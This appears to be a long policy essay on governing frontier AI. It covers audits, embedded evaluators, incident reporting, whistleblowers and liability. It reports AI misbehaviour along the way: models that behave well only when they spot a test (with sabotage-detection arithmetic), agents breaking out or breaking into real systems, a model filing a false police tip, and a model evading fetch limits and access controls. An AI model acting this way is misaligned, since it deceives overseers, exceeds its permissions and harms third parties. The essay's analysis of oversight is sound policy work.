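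Having several regulators also makes it more likely that at least one will abuse its power. If each had a 20% chance of being run by a vindictive official, the chance that at least one of three would be is about 49%. Under these laws the harm would be limited, because the most such an official could do is ask a court for a few million dollars. Three enforcers are safer than one while their powers are this small, but if each could block a model on its own authority, a single vindictive official could do serious damage.

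## Independent testing and audits

An attorney general who relies on press reports and whistleblowers will learn of most broken promises late, if at all. Independent assessors could find them earlier, because they examine a company's models and records before anything has gone wrong. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make such audits compulsory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Most of these pitfalls, such as an auditor's dependence on the client's fees, are familiar from accounting, but AI adds a new one because a model may be able to tell that someone is testing it.

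### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test, or evaluation, measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask it for help with a toxin, or have it attack a practice computer network. An audit examines whether a company's safety practices are sound and match what it says about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

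A company can fail an audit even if its model passes its tests. For example, testers might find that a chatbot refuses every question about weapons, but an auditor might then discover that 400 employees can switch the refusals off, or that the company is using a stronger model internally that no outsider has examined. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole by one part. An assessment limited to released products would also have missed the OpenAI agents that broke out in July.

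Audits can also be too narrow. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that includes a yearly independent audit. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the audit would test whether a company had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report was complete or whether it had good reasons for its redactions.

### An assessment from start to finish

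An assessment begins with an agreement on scope, and a badly chosen scope can determine the result in advance. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose a wide scope for frontier AI: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Social effects are an odd fit for a law against catastrophes. Addiction is a real harm, but a wider scope leaves a small team less time for each risk and gives an assessor with a grudge more to find fault with.

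The assessors then need access. With an ordinary customer account they can study only the finished product. Deeper access can include the model's internal workings, records of its training, figures on how the company divides its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. Companies now usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts give the companies a lot of influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

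The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Khan finds no agreed method of testing for loss of control or for AI that improves itself. A test can also understate what a model can do. For example, a tester who gave OpenAI's o1 only a few seconds per question would have found it much less capable.

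Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that some models may also behave well only because they have noticed the test. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of its real tasks. If it behaves the same way under test, an assessor who runs 200 independent tests has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one act of sabotage. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, the chance falls to about 18%. Restoring the 87% chance would take ten times as many tests of the same kind. It would be better to study the model's internal workings, or to read the logs of its ordinary work, when it has no reason to suspect a test.

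Tests can also miss a sudden jump in ability that comes after they finish. A Massachusetts proposal would allow up to 120 days between evaluations. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, progress over that period would be about twofold, or more than fourfold if automated research doubled the pace. Brundage and colleagues would therefore add automatic reviews after a new release or a serious incident, along with continuous monitoring of the parts of a system that change fastest.

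After a model is tested, someone must decide whether the results are acceptable. A model that answers 40% of a set of hard biology questions may be harmless or alarming, depending on which questions it gets right. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that a representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that Illinois's audit law would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The complaint is fair, because an auditor without a standard has to invent one, and the company can then dispute it.

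The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, normally gets the assessors' full report, and the public gets a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues want assessments to be kept up to date, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Each report would list the conditions under which its findings hold, and would lapse when those conditions changed.

The consequences of a bad audit result depend on who wants to act on it. The White House accord requires companies to hire auditors by 31 December, but these auditors answer to a committee of each company's own board, which may do nothing. Brundage and colleagues would make audits matter to customers and insurers, for example by having governments require audits of companies that sell AI for defence or health care. This would put pressure on companies without giving any official the power to forbid anything,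 though it would have little effect on models that a company never sells.

### The four assurance levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

| Level | What an outsider can conclude | Access needed | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A particular system has the properties the auditor reports, if the company's information is accurate | Limited, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
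| **AAL-2** | The auditor has looked at risks across the company and relied less on its word | More non-public information about the company as well as its models | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| **AAL-3** | The findings cover the full range of the company's systems and processes, and rest on few assumptions | Deep access throughout the company | No |
| **AAL-4** | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Enough to check the company's evidence without trusting the company | No |

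They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI in general. That may be enough for a company that wants to know whether its filters stop amateurs from making weapons, since it has good reason to give the auditor accurate information. It is much less reassuring for a company that is secretly racing to automate its own research, because the company could hand over genuine logs from one group of computers and never mention another.

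A law passed today therefore can't provide certainty, however large the fines. A legislature could require the second level from the leading companies fairly soon. If it required the fourth, auditors would have to refuse the work or sign something untrue.

### Government testers

Governments hold classified intelligence and employ specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons who can tell whether a model's answer would work. Private testers can't easily match these advantages. Khan agrees but adds that using them would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form. The government also lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' skilled staff, though it could acquire them. With only about five frontier laboratories to cover, Khan thinks state testing could be quicker to set up and more independent than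 an industry of private assessors built from nothing.

OpenAI's framework would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. An administration that disliked the tests could weaken them by leaving posts unfilled, without asking Congress to change the law.

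Removing the deadline, however, would let an official keep a critic's model off the market by never finishing the test. A better rule might send the model to a private assessor when the government runs late, so that the agency could not decide the outcome by delaying, whether deliberately or not.

The testing methods also need protection from company influence. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop its measurements together with the firms it would measure. CAISI would struggle without the firms' knowledge at first, but Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. That influence would be easier to see if CAISI consulted the public and gave written reasons for each change. These steps would also help with pressure from the White House, which a federal testing centre is poorly placed to resist.

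### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can also work in a company's offices for long periods. There they can watch how staff use unreleased models, read internal logs and ask questions when something looks odd. A model that behaves well only on tests is then less likely to mislead them, and the company has a harder time hiding a jump in ability between releases.

After several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators in 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to make such evaluators credible. According to the letter, no frontier company should own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, no payment should depend on the findings, and the evaluators should control what they write. Companies should also bring in several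 organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

These conditions leave out the pressures that build up when people work in the same building. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's longer set of independence rules, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary, plus shares, while he is still assessing it, and he also worries that a harsh report would mean no more invitations.

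The example doesn't show that any real evaluator has softened a finding. But Bak-Coleman reads the rules as a company's lawyer might, a sensible way to look for gaps when a single release could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Longer disclosure forms would reveal the job offer but wouldn't remove the fear of losing future access, because the company never has to state that threat. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, which would help with the problem of job offers. To remove the fear of losing access, someone other than the company has to choose the evaluator.

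Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's AB 1 on 7 December and summarises it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Under the bill, the state would assign embedded evaluators to "large frontier developers", defined as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 instead uses revenue, which can miss a company that has raised billions but sold little. AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the European figure.

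The bill would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. It counts recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, Mowshowitz explains. It also requires faster incident reports, strengthens whistleblower protections and has a section on penalties. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reports.

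Legislators have not yet voted on AB 1, but it has powerful backers. The Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is one of its sponsors. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act as drafted, the act could conflict with AB 1's testing requirements.

When the state assigns evaluators, a company cannot pick friendly ones. But an administration that wanted to trouble a particular developer could send it the most suspicious evaluators and send the most lenient ones to a rival. Drawing evaluators by lot from a qualified pool would remove most of that discretion. Rotating them regularly would also help keep them from becoming too friendly with a developer's staff.

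### Competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a bolder use of private assessors, which they call "regulatory markets". The government sets a goal, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each company must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government concentrates on supervising them. It can withdraw the licence of any regulator whose companies fail to meet the goal.

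A private regulator can replace a bad test more quickly than a government department could, and can pay its experts more. Politicians still decide how much risk is acceptable, a choice that engineers and auditors have no special right to make.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a similar scheme, based on independent verification organisations (IVOs). A state government first authorises a market of IVOs. A public authority uses public feedback to set goals for safety or acceptable risk. Licensed IVOs then work out technical criteria for meeting those goals and check whether companies satisfy them, according to Fathom's website. The Great American AI Act would have CAISI license IVOs to continually oversee frontier models.

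In Fathom's version, companies opt in to earn a mark of trust and some legal clarity, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require every regulated company to buy oversight. A voluntary scheme gives the state less power and could work well for a firm that sells AI to cautious hospitals. But the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. The compulsory version makes much more sense for catastrophic risk, where one careless company can harm everybody.

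Both versions let companies shop for a lenient verifier. Suppose there are five verifiers, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a particular unsafe model. A company that can try all five and publish only the result it likes has a 41% chance of getting an approval. Verifiers who know this may also relax their standards to attract business. Assigning one verifier at random would bring the chance back to 10%. Requiring companies to disclose every attempt would also help, as would the standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

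The government would have a harder time finding out which verifiers are good. With car accidents, it could compare their records after a year or two, but catastrophes are too rare for this. If a poor verifier's clients ran a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 90% chance of none in five years, and the verifier would look excellent. The government therefore has to check the verifiers' work rather than rely on their records. It could repeat a sample of their assessments, or plant a flaw in a model and see which verifiers find it.

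Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole in the White House accord. The gap is real, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from strict accreditation.

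There are also too few verifiers to form much of a market. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. During the debate on Illinois's audit requirement, one legislator said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, and amendments then clarified who could do the work. High standards will keep out unqualified auditors, but they may leave only two or three firms, which could charge what they liked. Those firms would also be very hard to punish, because a regulator can't easily withdraw a firm's licence when few or no others are qualified to examine a frontier model.

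### The Massachusetts provision

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate approved rules, set out in *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that would require large developers to hire outside auditors and evaluators. Once a year, an auditor would check whether the developer had complied with its safety duties and how well its internal controls worked. Separately, at least one evaluator would test the developer's models for every type of catastrophic risk and for their ability to automate AI research.

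The developer would publish its own risk report at least every 180 days. An independent evaluation would have to follow within 30 days of each report, with no more than 120 days between evaluations. A developer that published reports as rarely as the law allowed would therefore need about four evaluations a year. The evaluators would get the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to their questions.

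The evaluators would also review the company's risk report and say whether they disagreed with any of its claims, including its overall estimate of the danger. They would judge whether the company's redactions were appropriate, which closes the gap that Khan found in OpenAI's proposal. They would publish their report themselves within 30 days of delivering it, so the company could not withhold it.

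The rules on independence are more awkward because they bar an assessor from depending financially on the developer, yet let the developer pay for the work at market rates unless the state has arranged other funding. No payment may depend on the result. This is the usual compromise in auditing, but it looks weaker here because there are so few clients. An assessor that earned its income equally from five frontier companies would lose a fifth of its revenue if one of them left. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

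The provision includes some remedies. Before taking a job, each assessor must tell the attorney general who is paying for it and what other recent work it has done for the company. The attorney general must also arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provides the money, and may publish ratings of assessors. Those ratings could reflect feedback from developers, which seems unwise because an assessor might then receive a lower rating for annoying the company it examined.

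Its timetable also means that the first assessments could take place before anyone has decided who is qualified to do them. Audits and evaluations would start on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to produce the plan for qualifying evaluators.

The amendment sets no separate penalty for a bad evaluation and gives no one new power to block a model. It leaves penalties for breaking the rules to the larger bill, a $575.4 million economic development package that the Senate passed on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). A damning report could still frighten customers or give a prosecutor a reason to investigate.

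Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that OpenAI has warned the proposal would cause confusion. Anthropic has broken with its peers over it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The House version of the package contains no AI rules. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and that it will die if they do not agree by 5 January 2027. One of the senators in the talks sponsored the AI rules.

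### Who learns the secrets

These schemes place duties on a handful of developers, but they can also affect ordinary people's privacy. An evaluator who reads a model's logs to see how it behaves in use may also read what customers typed, including their medical worries and political opinions. A government that assigned the evaluators could be tempted to ask them for more than safety findings. The law should therefore forbid evaluators from passing on anything about identifiable users, except perhaps where someone's life is in immediate danger.

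An assessor may know company secrets that would help a rival copy a training method, a thief steal the model's weights, or a user get past its safeguards. The Massachusetts text lets developers limit note-taking and copying and require outsiders to read documents on company premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. But a company could use any of these protections to obstruct an audit. An auditor who can't take notes, for example, will struggle to prove what a document said. Someone outside the company therefore needs to settle quickly whether a restriction is reasonable.

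Using several assessors reduces the power of any one of them. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest, whether to please a company or an official. If the state acts on the majority view of three assessors, the chance that dishonest assessors control the result is 2.8%. But three teams are also more likely to leak than one. If each has a 2% chance of leaking something dangerous in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 5.9%. Several teams could still share the work safely if each saw only the records it needed.

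Keeping fact-finding separate from the power to give orders also helps. In Massachusetts, the evaluators could embarrass a company but not stop it. AB 1 lets an agency issue emergency orders, so a vindictive evaluator would have to persuade the agency to act. That protection would weaken if the agency could choose the evaluator and then act on the report without showing it to a court.

Companies generally have more ways to contest a finding than the public does. Brundage and colleagues would let them correct factual errors before publication, and a company that loses a licence or a sale can usually afford a lawsuit. Someone exposed to the risk has no comparable way to challenge an assessor who wrongly calls a model safe. Publishing the evaluators' disagreements, as Massachusetts proposes, would at least give that person something to show a journalist or a legislator.

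## Incident reports, shared warnings and whistleblowers

Outside assessors learn only about what they examine. When something goes wrong between their visits, the company's staff usually find out first, and everyone else depends on them to report it. Regulators need to hear about accidents, rival companies need warnings about faults their own systems may share, and the public needs at least a summary. Employees need a safe way to contradict their employer. Reporting duties give the state much less power than licensing would, because a company that files a report can carry on working. These duties become more dangerous if officials start to expect reports about a company's customers as well as its models.

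### What companies must report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. In the statute, which AGORA archives, four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
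- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three rules apply only after harm has occurred. If a thief copied a model's weights and did nothing with them for a month, the company would not have to report the theft during that month, when a warning would be most useful. Only the rule on deception covers near misses, and it covers very few.

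New York adopted the same definition but set a shorter deadline. Governor Hochul's office gave it as 72 hours when she signed the RAISE Act. The European deadlines below come from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that have not signed the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act.

| | California | New York (from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
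| **What counts** | The four events above | Same as California | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious security breaches, including theft of weights |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
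| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Illinois's SB 315 follows California's template. Of the rules in the table, only the European ones cover a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

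Californians can't use the state's public-records law to see these reports. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to keep the summary vague to stop readers from guessing which company it describes. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only the companies' reports.

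Ziosi and co-authors expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious, and they want California to make sure the government gets enough information about them. The law did not cover several incidents in 2026.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company had told it never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

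The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each affected government agency and briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for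 its internal evaluations.

No incident-reporting law required Anthropic to report the tip. Nobody was hurt, and the model had not deceived its developer. SB 53 might not have covered Haiku, since it is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the law's computing threshold. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. The tip went to spam, so it did not come close to causing the serious harm that European law requires before a company must report. If officers had acted on the tip and injured an innocent person, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control. Even then, its lawyers could have argued that the model had stayed within its instructions.

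If the tip had counted as an incident, Anthropic would have met California's 13 October deadline with six days to spare but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by about six days. But 81 days passed between the tip and the call to the police, and for the first 72 days Anthropic did not know what its model had done. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that part of the delay, and it gives a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents.

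A law could instead require developers to search the logs of their own tests at fixed intervals. A search every 30 days would have found the tip by 17 August at the latest, if it worked. But searches can miss incidents. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records that contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else as serious, but that result depends partly on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models.

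### Warnings between companies

Anthropic began the July search because OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the earliest of the three cases Anthropic found dated from April. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. All four break-ins happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. Any other developer that used the partner's tests would have wanted to know about the mistake.

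Government testers can give warnings too. In August the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in such tests, but has since stopped doing this. The report therefore also disclosed a weakness in the institute's own methods, which a company selling the model would have had more reason to play down.

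The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities (such as a way around a model's safeguards), threats (such as a group trying to misuse models) and worrying new capabilities. The agreement is voluntary and private, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which also set up the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, created an "AI security clearinghouse" where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work with the government to find and repair software flaws. Taking part doesn't require them to admit breaking any rule, which should make them more willing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* raises concerns about the whole order because it relies on executive discretion and could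 reward firms with good access to the White House. A sensible precaution would be for the clearinghouse to send urgent warnings to every affected company at the same time, so that officials could not give favored companies a head start on repairs.

Companies also have to be careful about antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers can therefore probably exchange details of an attack, but if they agree to hold back their next models until all of them have fixed the same fault, a court might see a conspiracy to restrict supply, even if their reasons are good. News of a dangerous new capability is harder to classify, because it is a safety warning but rivals can also learn from it how far ahead a competitor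 is. A narrow exemption could cover warnings about specified dangers, while leaving prices, customers and release dates under the ordinary law.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and nearly crashed the same way. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

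The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out about it another way. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. NASA says the system has received more than two million reports and has never revealed the identity of anyone who sent one.

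SB 53 contains no such protection, so a developer that reports an incident may be giving the attorney general evidence against itself. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that the state will discover an unreported incident and fine it the maximum of $1 million. The expected cost of not reporting is then $100,000. The earlier estimate was that a month is worth $440 million, so if reporting carries even a 1% chance of delaying a new model by a month, its expected cost is about $4.4 million.

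However, copying the aviation system exactly would be a mistake. A pilot's report can stay anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies could have filed a report about a million-chip training run. Pilots also have a strong reason to want the system to work, because they can die in the crashes they fail to prevent. And a company may have taken its risk deliberately to beat a rival, in which case full immunity would let it report the risk and then take it again without penalty.

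A more limited protection would suit AI better. The state could promise not to use a company's prompt report of a near miss as evidence against it, while remaining free to punish actual harm, concealment and deliberate violations. It could also have a separate body collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation. Individual engineers could report to the same body, since a frontier company employs enough of them to give each some anonymity.

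### Protection for staff who speak up

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

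People who resign can speak more freely, but they can no longer see what the company does next. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many do, the companies may find it harder to build dangerous systems, but fewer people inside will be willing to report one.

SB 53 offers fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. A company may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and it may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a dismissed employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would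 have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy, which stays in force while the company appeals.

The main gap is the definition of "covered employee". It includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and omits contractors and former employees. An engineer who trains models may notice a danger before the safety team does. Older Californian law protects that engineer when they report a violation of the law, but many dangerous decisions will be lawful under a weak safety framework.

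SB 53 also does not protect statements to the press. This is understandable, since a leaked document could show a thief how to steal a model. But it leaves employees who think the authorities have ignored a report with no other protected way to raise their concern, and those who suspect officials of protecting a favoured company are in a worse position still. Protecting everyone who works on frontier models, including contractors, would close most of the gap without revealing secrets to the press. A right to take unanswered reports to a legislative committee that can handle secrets would help with the rest.

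### Findings too dangerous to publish

Sometimes a detailed public warning would cause harm. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks.

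The National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

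When security researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline stops the manufacturer from ignoring the problem. Cryptographic flaws are harder to fix because so many systems rely on the same methods. In 2022 the White House set 2035 as its target for moving federal systems to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. If a newly found weakness took even a quarter as long to fix, publishing it after 90 days would help attackers for years.

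Telling only the NSA has a serious drawback, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before the company learned of it. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw that spring, and criminals soon used it in an attack that disrupted hospitals across England. A company with a dangerous finding should therefore also tell a civilian agency whose only job is defence. The government could then keep the details secret for a limited period, but would need a court's approval to extend it.

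### Keeping reports from becoming surveillance

Companies already look for misuse by their customers. Anthropic (2026) published a set of cases that September in which it labeled each group it had observed abusing its models, much as security firms label groups of hackers. Most people would want a company to act if it saw someone building a biological weapon. But a law that punished companies for every plotter they missed would push them to read everyone's conversations and report anything odd.

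American banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions and are not allowed to tell the customers concerned. They can be penalized for missing one but risk very little by reporting too many. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the Treasury's financial-crime bureau.

The numbers would be worse for AI because catastrophic plots are rare. If 1,000 of a service's billion users were planning an attack, a detector that caught 99% of the plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would produce 990 correct reports and about a million false ones. Police would have to investigate roughly a thousand innocent people for each real plotter, and officials would hold a very large file of private conversations about weapons, politics and despair.

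Lawmakers can avoid most of this by requiring reports about events and models, not people. California's reporting form requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so a company can complete it without naming a user. Congress took another useful precaution in its 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats by requiring companies to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. An AI law could also specify that companies have no duty to search private conversations, that police need a warrant to read them except when someone's life is in immediate danger, and that no agency may use an incident report for an unrelated purpose such as immigration enforcement.

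A duty to search logs can respect the same limit. The break-ins and the false tip all happened during companies' or governments' own tests, so investigators could have found them without reading any customer's messages.

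## Liability and insurance

People hurt in an AI accident can sue the developer, and a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent accidents. Incident reports may also help prevent accidents, but they don't compensate the victims. Liability doesn't require developers to get official permission before releasing a model. It also doesn't require officials to know which precautions would work, which is useful because developers themselves often don't know.

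Legal scholars disagree about how much lawsuits can do to reduce AI risk. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see them mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants them to play a much larger role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI, which is that developers take risks whose harms fall on other people.

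### What a claimant must prove

Tort law covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Three of its rules matter most here:

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | A company that followed common practice will usually win |
| **Strict liability** | The developer's abnormally dangerous activity caused the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous | Careful companies pay too |
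| **Punitive damages** | The developer is liable and also acted with malice or recklessness | The award can exceed the harm |

According to Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, negligence is the only one of these routes clearly open to people harmed by AI under current American law. Courts apply it narrowly. After a road accident, they consider whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. They would probably likewise examine a developer's tests and filters, but not its decision to release the model. Suppose a company does all the usual testing, and a criminal then gets round its safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the company would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

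Strict liability would close that gap. It already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, because these activities are uncommon and dangerous even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to treat creating powerful, poorly understood AI systems the same way. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, though a judge might object that AI is not uncommon because a billion people use it. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

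Strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many potential victims already have insurance, so making companies insure against the same injuries means paying for the cover twice. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that people would be worse off if the extra cost exceeded the gain in safety. This is a good objection to strict liability for every chatbot mistake, but a much weaker one for mass death, where the aim is to prevent the harm and few victims would live to make a claim. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different rules for different AI harms, which would allow a legislature to reserve strict liability for the worst.

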